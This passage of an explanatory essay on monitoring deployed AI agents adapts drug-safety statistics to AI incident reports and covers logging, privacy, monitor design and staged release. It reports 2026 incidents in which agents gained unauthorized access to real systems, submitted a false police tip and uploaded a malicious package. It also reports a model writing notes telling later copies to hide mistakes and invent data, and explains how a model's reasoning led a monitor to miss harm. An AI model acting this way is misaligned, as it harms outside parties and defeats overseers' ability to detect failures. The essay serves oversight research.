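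The 135 runs provide less evidence than 135 independent runs would, because they reused five data streams with different forecasting models, detector settings and random numbers. Some of the alarms may also reflect real changes in the weather or traffic, which even "clean" data can contain. Forecasting also differs from counting an agent's failures, but a deployed assistant has daily and weekly cycles, outages and users who repeat the same task, so its failures are also unlikely to be independent.

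### Calibration on clean data

A developer can measure this problem by running the detector on data known to contain nothing to find. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues did this in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), using records of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. They chose 93 negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccine does not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm was false. They tested each one monthly for nine months. They compared rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, and also compared each person with themselves at other times.

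| Correction | False alarms, compared with the previous year | False alarms, each person compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Calibration adjusts the alarm threshold for the bias measured with negative controls. In the comparison with the previous year, correcting for repeated looks removed about a third of the false alarms, while calibration removed more than 60%. Comparing people with themselves left so little bias that neither correction mattered much, so a better comparison can prevent most of the false alarms.

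Calibration misses more real harms because it raises the threshold. It also assumes that the bias in the harm under study resembles the bias in the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption a leap of faith, but a smaller one than assuming no bias at all.

For an AI product, the equivalent is to replay the whole detector over past periods when nothing important changed. The developer should keep the runs in their original order, because shuffling them would break up the clusters and cycles and make the detector look as reliable as it did on Han and Qu's artificial data. By the rule of three, showing that false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of such periods takes about 60 periods without a single alarm, or five years of data if each period lasts a month. Including many unaffected configurations from the same months adds data, but less than the same number of independent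 configurations would, because one outage can affect all of them at once.

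## Can incident reports reveal a harmful combination?

A sequential test requires the number of runs. Often the only evidence is a set of reports from people who believe an AI product harmed them, and nobody outside the company knows how many others used the same configuration without trouble. Drug safety researchers handle the same problem by comparing reports with each other. Their methods can flag a suspicious pair of medicines, and the same arithmetic would work for AI components. The main obstacle is that AI incident reports rarely include the configuration.

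Reports are worth the effort because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38% of incidents.

### Counts without a number of uses

If reports of an assistant deleting data double in a year, the assistant may have become more dangerous, it may have twice as many users, or its users may have become twice as likely to report a problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) measures how misleading such counts can be for self-driving cars, one of the few AI products whose amount of use is public. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The paper compares the collision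 reports with entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories.

From 2019 to early 2025, the two monthly counts were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The database also included some crashes that happened outside California or involved Teslas with a human supervising, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a count of news stories is a poor substitute for a failure rate.

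### Comparing reports with other reports

Without a number of uses, drug safety researchers ask whether a harm takes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about AI coding assistants. Forty of them concern one configuration, and 8 of those 40 mention deleted data. Of the other 960 reports, 48 mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is

(8 / 40) / (48 / 960) = 20% / 5% = 4

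*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three conditions for an alert: at least 3 reports of the harm, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the harm and the drug were unrelated. It is about 16 here, so this configuration meets all three conditions. Another rule, from a study in the catalogue of EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, requires at least 3 reports and a 95% interval for the ratio that lies entirely above 1. The interval here runs from 2.0 to 7.9, so the configuration meets that rule too.

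Evans and colleagues applied their conditions to UK reports on 15 new drugs and got 481 alerts. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably symptoms of the disease being treated, and 17% were unexplained. The known side effects show that the method can find real harms, but the researchers still had to investigate the unexplained alerts, about 80 in all.

The ratio does not measure how much more dangerous a configuration is. Suppose the configuration also becomes slow, and 40 more users report the slowness. The share of its reports that mention deleted data drops from 8 in 40 to 8 in 80, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2, although the assistant deletes as much as before. For the same reason, a configuration with few other faults will look worse than it is.

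### From one component to a pair

A high ratio shows that a configuration has an unusual pattern of reports, but the combination may not be the cause. In *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (2007), Norén, Sundberg and colleagues introduced a measure called Omega to find harmful pairs of drugs in the World Health Organization's database, which then held 3.8 million reports.

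Omega starts from four groups of reports: those that list neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. In each group, the analyst divides the number of reports that mention the harm by the number that don't, which gives the odds. If the drugs don't interact, the expected odds for the pair are

odds with the first alone + odds with the second alone − odds with neither

This is the additive rule from the first section, with odds instead of failure rates. The method uses reports of other harms in place of the missing number of uses, assuming that neither drug changes how often those harms occur. If a drug alone appears to reduce the harm, the method treats it as having no effect.

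The analyst converts the expected odds back into a share and multiplies it by the number of reports on the pair, which gives E, the expected number of reports of the harm. If the actual number is N, then

Ω = log₂[(N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An Omega of 0 means the pair has as many reports of the harm as expected, and an Omega of 1 means roughly twice as many. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts keeps a single report from causing an alarm. For example, one report where the analyst expected 0.01 would be a hundredfold excess without the adjustment, but is threefold with it. The method raises an alert if the lower end of the 95% interval for Omega is above zero, which takes at least three reports.

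The table applies this to two invented coding assistants. Each has 1,000 reports, divided in the same way.

| Components in use | Reports | Assistant A: deleted data | Assistant B: deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 30 | 18 |
| Browser alone | 240 | 12 | 18 |
| Memory alone | 120 | 6 | 12 |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected with both | | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Omega | | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Lower end of 95% interval | | 0.60 | −0.68 |

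Both assistants have a proportional reporting ratio of 4 for the version with both the browser and the memory. For assistant A, neither component alone changes the share of reports that mention deleted data, so only two such reports were expected, and the eight received raise an alert. For assistant B, each component alone raises the share, and these separate effects together account for most of the eight reports, so an alert would require 12 reports of deleted data among the 40.

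An example from the real database shows why Norén and colleagues added the effects instead of multiplying them. Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil both lower blood fats, and taking them together can cause dangerous muscle breakdown. That harm appeared in 0.1% of reports that listed neither drug, 4% of those with gemfibrozil alone, 25% of those with cerivastatin alone and 76% of those with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 27% for the pair, so the actual figure is nearly three times as high. Multiplying them predicts about 94%, which would make the pair look safer than expected. Omega also flagged terfenadine with ketoconazole, from only five reports of a dangerous heart rhythm.

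Doctors already knew about both pairs, so the results don't show that Omega gives early warning. Omega is also conservative, and in a simulation in *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions*, it found only 3% to 24% of true interactions when there were very few reports of harm for each pair. Hult, Sartori and colleagues (2020) noted in *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* that drug safety centers made limited use of interaction screening in their regular work, despite a large body of research.

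An alert from either method is only a signal, so the natural next step for an AI product would be to run all four configurations in a factorial experiment.

### How quickly the data thin out

Each component added to a suspected combination leaves fewer reports to analyze. If users of the coding assistant, which has ten settings with three options each, chose all the options equally often, a given pair of options would appear in about 111 of 1,000 reports and in 6 of the 56 that mention deleted data. A given triple would appear in 37 reports and 2 deletions, and a given group of four in 12 reports and fewer than one deletion. With about two deletion reports, the average triple would fall short of the three that Omega needs. Real users choose some options rarely, and combinations of those would have even fewer reports.

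Much larger databases have the same problem. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2026) searched two years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration for drug combinations linked to muscle disease. Only 536 of the 1.6 million reports mentioned the disease. The drug classification used in the study has 6,809 drugs and drug families, which can form about 23 million pairs and 53 billion triples. Testing them all was impossible, so the study used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most suspicious combinations found so far.

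The search flagged 682 drugs and combinations as suspicious, but only 107 remained after a correction designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the list. One of the strongest combined four drugs: metformin, prasugrel, bisoprolol and simvastatin. Only nine patients had taken all four, and all nine had the muscle disease. A follow-up analysis found that three of the drugs explained almost the entire signal, and that prasugrel added nothing significant. A more convincing result was the pair cyclosporine and colchicine. Their interaction remained clear after the researchers allowed for the effect of each drug, and doctors had already described it.

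Combining evidence about similar harms can help when reports are scarce. Standard methods treat "eyelid swelling" and "swelling around the eye" as unrelated, so they may miss a problem when the evidence for each is weak. In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) also used evidence about harms with similar meanings when assessing each one. On 69 new drugs, their method found 57% of the side effects that later appeared on the drugs' labels, compared with 50% for the standard method, and found them five months sooner on average. The false alarm rate also rose, from about 25% to 32%. An analyst could link AI incident reports of "deleted a folder" and "overwrote a database" in the same way.

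### Biases in the reports

Most harms go unreported, but this matters less than one might expect. If users of one configuration report every kind of problem half as often as other users, that configuration's total reports and deletion reports both halve, so the ratio stays the same. If all users report deleted data three times as readily as other faults, the ratio in the first example falls from 4 to 3.1, but the reporting odds ratio, a closely related measure, stays at 4.75. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues showed in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that certain kinds of under-reporting do not affect odds ratios.

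Neither measure can correct for under-reporting that depends on the combination of configuration and harm, which is the kind publicity produces. Suppose a configuration is no worse than any other, and 2 of its 40 reports involve deleted data. A news story about the configuration then makes its users four times as likely to report deletions. The count becomes 8 of 46, the ratio rises to about 3.5, and the configuration meets all three conditions for an alert.

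Publicity also affects which problems people notice. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy led to quick action partly because the model's replies were funny or alarming and easy to share. Reports of a dull fault that affects a small group of users may never spread as widely.

Duplicates can do even more damage because they look like a strong pattern. Norén and colleagues removed suspected duplicates before screening the whole WHO database, and still got 14,927 alerts. Of the 20 strongest, 10 came from one series of 25 reports that listed the same five medicines. Another 3 involved about 600 very similar reports that a law firm had sent to a drug company. Those reports described different patients, but they weren't independent evidence. For AI products, a viral post that thousands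 of people copy into a complaint form could have the same effect.

Missing details usually hide a real interaction rather than create a false one. Suppose half the people who used assistant A with both components forget to mention the memory. Their reports move to the "browser alone" group, which makes the browser look riskier and leaves only 4 deletions among 20 reports for the pair. The lower end of Omega's interval falls from 0.60 to −0.36, and the alert disappears. Timing is often missing too. Bangard and colleagues point out that drug reports often omit dates, so two medicines on the same report may not have been in the patient's body at the same time.

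Analysts can catch some of these errors by reading the reports. The third-strongest alert in the published list from the WHO screen linked "drug abuse" to the painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram. Pharmacists had confused the brand names Celebrex and Celexa and given patients the wrong drug. The alert revealed a real danger, even though its label was wrong and the drugs did not interact.

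### What an AI report would need to include

To calculate Omega for AI products, an analyst would need these details in every report:

- the model version, scaffold version, tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions in use at the time, including any that the reporter doesn't suspect
- a clear difference between "switched off" and "not known" for each component
- the type of harm, from a fixed list, with space for a description
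- the date of the failure as well as the date of the report
- an identifier for the run, so that the analyst can find duplicates

The analyst would also need reports of many other harms on the same form, to serve as the comparison.

None of the main reporting templates seems to cover all of this, judging by Sidhu and colleagues' comparison. The European Commission's template identifies the product by its registration number and its software and firmware versions. The software version might be enough to look up the scaffold, but not the tools a particular user had switched on. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asks about the system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggests attaching the developer's technical documentation, which describes the product as shipped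 rather than as the user had set it up.

Public databases are even less suited to the task. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, ranging from self-driving car incidents to deepfakes. It offers several classification schemes, including one for technical causes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Dai and colleagues note that the entries are mostly news events, so an analyst can do little more than estimate how often each type of event occurs. Some entries don't involve a malfunction, such as one about New Orleans police using facial recognition software despite a ban.

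No one appears to have published a proportional reporting ratio or an Omega for AI configurations. The closest work, which includes the self-driving car example, tries to estimate a rate from public counts. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents, using the popularity of open-source deepfake software as a rough measure of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attempts something similar for chatbots and self-harm, and concludes that imperfect public data can still support a meaningful analysis. Both studies examine whether a type of harm is becoming more common, not which components are responsible.

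### Legal duties and proposals

New laws will produce more reports, but probably not the kind needed for this analysis. The table lists the main reporting duties as of July 2026, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
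| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control over an advanced model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.) New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version had its own definition, tied to a critical-harm threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

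The California rule on deception is the only one of these that clearly covers an event before anyone is hurt. A coding assistant deleting a project folder would not normally fall under either law. Even if every company complied, regulators would have a few very serious cases and none of the ordinary reports that a reporting ratio needs for comparison. California's rules for self-driving cars are much more useful for measuring risk, because they require companies to report every collision and the mileage.

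*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems in areas such as medicine, aviation and computer security, and recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports. Developers would have to report certain severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones. The mandatory list would start short because broad rules tend to overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Other researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss. Their approach has an advantage for detecting harmful combinations, because it would require the reports of lesser events that the combined approach leaves to volunteers. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems may still miss many events even when the law protects people who report. The US aviation system, for example, shields pilots from some penalties, while the AI Incident Database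 offers no formal protection.

Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about one AI system at a time from the people it affects, then looking for patterns in the reports. They call this aggregated individual reporting, and they know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. It is better suited to finding harmful combinations than a general database is, because all the reports concern versions of the same product. They have studied a smaller example, in which a hospital system collected clinicians' feedback on an AI tool that writes up appointments.

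A developer that runs the incident reporting system knows exactly when it changed a feature and can fix the problem, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body is more independent but knows little beyond what the reports contain. Most users couldn't name their scaffold version, so the simplest solution may be a report button in the product that attaches the configuration automatically. A developer with such a button would also know how many runs each configuration had, so it could calculate failure rates directly. Reporting ratios would be most useful to a regulator or research group that received such reports from several companies without the usage figures.

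## How should monitoring of a deployed system be designed?

A developer can read its own agents' trajectories to find failures without waiting for incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic found several serious failures this way in 2026, but most of them weeks or months late. A better design must catch failures sooner without overwhelming reviewers with false alarms, and record enough to show which combination of model, tools and scaffold was responsible.

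### How the failures of 2026 came to light

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, the agent had failed to get non-public data from another health agency before it retrieved some from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

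On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

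Anthropic had already found more serious cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 trajectories from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The search had missed some trajectories, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's September assessment described a wider search of 481 million trajectories, which found nothing else as serious.

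All four incidents happened during hacking exercises built by one outside supplier. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the tests could measure their full ability. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Incident | What came together | Happened | Company found it | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
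| Medicare portal | Internal model without the usual safeguards, web access, a question it couldn't answer from public data, a flaw in the portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False police tip | Browser that could submit real forms, random pages, no rule about forms | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No cybersecurity safeguards, a hacking exercise, an accidental internet connection, a target the model had made unreachable, a faulty command for giving up | January | August | By September |

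The second column lists the parts that were present, but for most of them nobody has tested whether the failure would have happened without them. Anthropic did test one in another of the four incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When researchers reran the model from points in the original trajectory, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the business was real barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero, so the lack of a clear limit was part of the combination that led to the failure.

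The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder but also depended on details of the setup. In one, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

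Monitoring should start when an agent can first reach real systems, even if its developer still regards the work as a test. Most of these failures happened in tests, which the companies had monitored less closely than other work. Most were found by searching old trajectories, often after a different incident had shown what to look for. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI's wider review had led it to notify dozens of outside organizations by 25 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation trajectories after the fact. A random 10% sample would have missed all seven runs involved in Anthropic's four incidents 48% of the time, and a 1% sample would have missed them all 93% of the time.

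### Record the configuration that actually ran

Anthropic's July search was incomplete because the company had to work out which runs might have had internet access. If each run's trajectory had included an accurate record of its network access, a simple database query would have found the runs with internet access.

The record has to describe what the agent could actually do. In these tests, a log copied from the instructions would have read "no internet". A better log would come from a program that tries to connect to an outside address at the start of each run and records the result. Anthropic now tells its outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation.

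Besides the configuration details that an incident report needs, the log should include:

- a code computed from the exact text of the instructions, which changes whenever someone edits them
- the safeguards and monitors that were switched on, with their versions
- changes during the run, such as a new permission, a summary of the context or a practice page that failed to load
- one identifier for the whole run, which the scaffold passes to every tool and every other agent it starts
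- the probability that the developer would select this run for close review, which it needs later to calculate failure rates

Changes during a run matter because a system may fail in a different configuration from the one it started with. The model that submitted a real government form began with a working plan to use a practice copy, but once the copy was gone, it had a live form and the same instructions.

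### Who can see what

A complete log is hardest to keep when several companies supply the parts, for example if the maker of the coding assistant buys its model from one company and its browser tool from another.

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Text sent to the model, its replies and the tool calls it requests | The permissions, and what the tool calls changed |
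| Assistant maker | Scaffold, settings, tool calls and their results | Changes inside the model or the browser tool |
| Tool maker | Requests to the tool and what it did | The user's request, and why the agent made the call |
| User | The finished work and some of the harm | Most of the steps in between |

Suppose a misleading web page causes the assistant to delete a customer's files. The model maker sees a plausible command, the tool maker sees an ordinary page request, and the user sees that the files are missing. Only the assistant maker can connect these observations, and it can do so only if its logs use the same run identifier throughout.

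The NIST report by Rao and colleagues lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems in monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. One of those papers notes that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. According to another, a model maker doesn't know how people use its model unless the companies that build on it monitor that use and share what they learn. Workshop participants also had trouble seeing what outside applications did with their data and which AI services employees were using through personal accounts.

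The NIST report collects expert opinion and published work, so it can't show how often a missing log has hidden a failure. It also found no settled standard for identifying agents. One proposal it cites would extend OAuth, a common system for granting software access to accounts, with credentials for agents. A website's operator could then see which agent made a request and whom to contact, but only if the agent presented its credentials.

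### Privacy and how long to keep the records

Trajectories can contain medical questions, company secrets and the contents of private files. They can also contain information about people who never used the AI. During its attack, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded records of the real company's users, so the log of the failure contained their data.

Rao and colleagues report two obstacles to sharing such logs between companies. The law may require consent from the people whose data is in the logs, and a provider may have promised its business customers to keep their activity private. Even after names are removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it.

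Even a list of settings can identify someone. The assistant with ten three-option settings has 59,049 configurations, so 100,000 users would average fewer than two per configuration. An analyst can avoid this by sharing counts for pairs of options. If users choose options evenly, each pair covers about 11,000 people. Pair counts are also what an analyst needs to look for most two-part interactions.

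Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence of failures. A developer that kept trajectories for 30 days would have deleted the records of all three incidents in the first table before anyone looked for them. Those runs were tests, so keeping them longer would have had little effect on customers' privacy. For customers' runs, the developer could keep the settings, the types of action and the monitor's scores for a year, and delete the full text after a month unless an alert or a random sample had selected it. But if researchers discovered a new kind of failure in month six, they could search most of the older runs only for signs of it in the settings, action types and scores.

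### Judge the whole trajectory

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps, as happened with OpenAI's paused long-running model. A monitor that reads only the start of a run can miss problems that appear late. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its permitted target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and the run ended fewer than 300 actions later.

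The monitor also has to read any text the scaffold passes to later instances of the model. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes written notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports such notes in roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries during training. Someone who read only the final answer might see no sign that the data were invented.

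Reading everything can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the trajectories of three incidents. One was auto mode, a safeguard from its coding product that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Another was the offline monitor, which reads trajectories afterwards, including the model's reasoning.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
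|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions flagged by the offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged once the model had written about the harm |
| Actions flagged with the reasoning removed | About 50% | Not reported | None |

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and real systems installed it. Throughout the run, its reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Because of that reasoning, the offline monitor judged that nobody could be harmed. Hiding the reasoning raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%. For the research model, hiding the reasoning lowered that share, because the monitor detected the harm only after the model had described it.

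A developer should run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This catches more failures but can nearly double the number of false alarms.

The monitor also needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic suspects that auto mode did poorly on the research model partly because it was instructed not to block ordinary hacking exercises. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but they would also stop legitimate exercises because they react to the description of any hacking exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the permitted scope of each exercise, and to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

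In August, Anthropic introduced a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behavior seen in the earlier incidents. But the monitor was built in response to those incidents, so this is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar failure.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant completes 10 million runs, and 100 of them contain a serious failure. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

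If π is the prevalence of failures, d the share the monitor detects and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here, only 0.9% of alarms are true, or about one in 112. Checking all the alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks.

A second check can make the work manageable. If a slower, more careful monitor examines only the flagged runs, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. A person could check these in about 30 hours. The table compares this with some alternatives.

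| Design | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One monitor that detects 99% of failures | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| One monitor with a tenth of the false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two checks | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks that tend to make the same mistakes | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on the number of false alarms, and improving detection from 90% to 99% barely changes it. The last row assumes that the second check keeps 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, which could happen if both monitors read the same misleading text. A developer should therefore measure the second check on runs the first has already flagged, because its performance on ordinary runs is a poor predictor of its performance on these harder cases.

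The second check also discards nine real failures, so the two checks together miss 19 out of 100. If a single failure could be disastrous, a looser second check may be better. One that keeps 99% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones would leave 89 true alarms and 500 false ones, which would take about 98 hours to review.

Knowing a run's configuration also helps. Suppose half of the failures occur in the 1% of runs that combine a browser, shared memory and permission to delete files. In those 100,000 runs, the first monitor would raise 45 true alarms and 100 false ones. People could review all 145 directly and leave the other 9,945 alarms to the second check.

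The hypothetical prevalence of 0.001% is within the range that developers have reported. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's offline monitoring found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and making unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These are rates of detected failures, so the true rates are higher if the monitor missed any.

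Anthropic's search of 481 million trajectories first selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, because people would have needed more than 700 working years to read them at ten minutes each. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four successes out of four are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

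### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full conversation, including tool calls and the agent's reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million, one in 20,000 trajectories triggered a moderate alert. The rate of actual failures could be lower or higher, depending on how many alerts were false and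 how many failures the monitor missed.

The uncovered 0.1% could still be tens of thousands of runs. It came mainly from custom or local setups, which standard tests are also least likely to have included. The system's limits also mattered outside coding. Three months after the announcement, the Medicare agent was working on an internal research test, and OpenAI found that breach only through a later review.

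OpenAI's best evidence about missed failures is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. Two independent lists of failures can be used to estimate how many are on neither, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the monitor finds M failures, employees report E, and B are on both lists, the estimated total is

M × E / B

Suppose the monitor finds 90 failures and employees report 20, of which 18 are on both lists. The monitor caught 90% of the failures that employees reported, so it probably caught about 90% of all failures, which would put the total at about 100. In OpenAI's case, every failure that employees reported was also on the monitor's list, so the same calculation gives an estimate of zero missed failures.

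The precision of that estimate depends on the number of employee reports. By the rule of three, catching all of 30 reported failures would be consistent with a monitor that misses up to 10% of such failures, and catching all of 300 with one that misses up to 1%.

The lists also aren't independent, because people and monitors both tend to notice obvious failures. For example, a system might have 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones. The monitor catches 95 of the obvious failures and 30 of the subtle ones. Employees report 20 failures, all obvious, and the monitor also caught 19 of them. The formula estimates about 132 failures in total when there are actually 200, so it leaves out most of the failures the monitor missed.

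Reading a random sample of unflagged runs avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged runs and find no failures, 10 million runs could still contain up to 1,000 missed failures. Lowering that limit to 20 would require reading 1.5 million runs. Inserting records of known failures among the real runs and counting how many the monitor catches takes less work, but it measures detection only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to insert.

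### Sample risky configurations more heavily

Reviewers find more failures if they concentrate on risky configurations. To estimate the overall failure rate from such a sample, the developer can weight each failure by one divided by the probability of selecting that run, as Williams and colleagues suggested for replayed conversations.

In the earlier example, 10 million runs contain 100 failures, half of them in the riskiest 1% of runs. The developer has the resources to read 100,000 runs closely.

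| | Reviewed at random | Half the reviews on the risky 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risky runs reviewed | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Other runs reviewed | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures found, on average | 1 | About 25 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | About 100 | About 100 |

The targeted sample finds about 25 times as many failures, so engineers have far more to learn from. It also gives a good estimate of the failure rate in the risky configuration. But its estimate of total failures is no more precise than the random sample's, because half of the failures are in the other configurations. Reviewers usually find none there, and finding just one would add 198 to the estimate.

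The developer should keep sampling the configurations it thinks are safe, because any combination whose danger nobody has recognized will be among them. If such a combination has no chance of being sampled, no weighting can correct the estimated failure rate. New configurations deserve extra attention until they have a track record. For example, reviewers might read all of the first 1,000 runs with a new tool, then gradually read a smaller share.

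### Release in stages

A staged release limits how many people a failure can affect before the developer notices it. The size of each stage should depend on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. If the two checks together catch 81% of failures, 3,700 runs without a confirmed failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 37,000 runs, and lowering it to 0.001% takes 370,000.

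If an update failed in 0.1% of runs, a first stage of 3,700 runs would produce about four failures, compared with about 1,000 a day in a full release with a million daily runs.

Each stage also has to last long enough for failures to be found. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, so a one-week stage would have ended before either was found. Faster detection allows shorter stages and therefore faster releases. The stage should also include some runs as long as those users will eventually start.

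Developers can expand a system's permissions in stages, just as they can expand access to more users. A browser agent might start with permission to read pages, then to fill in forms without sending them, and finally to submit them. It could not have sent the false police tip in the first two stages. When the developer first enables forms and memory together, it should go back to a small rollout, even if each has worked well on its own.

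### Set the pause rules in advance

A developer that waits for a failure before deciding what would justify a pause will be making the decision under pressure, perhaps with customers relying on the product. It can write the rules beforehand and give a named person the authority to apply them. For the coding assistant, they might be:

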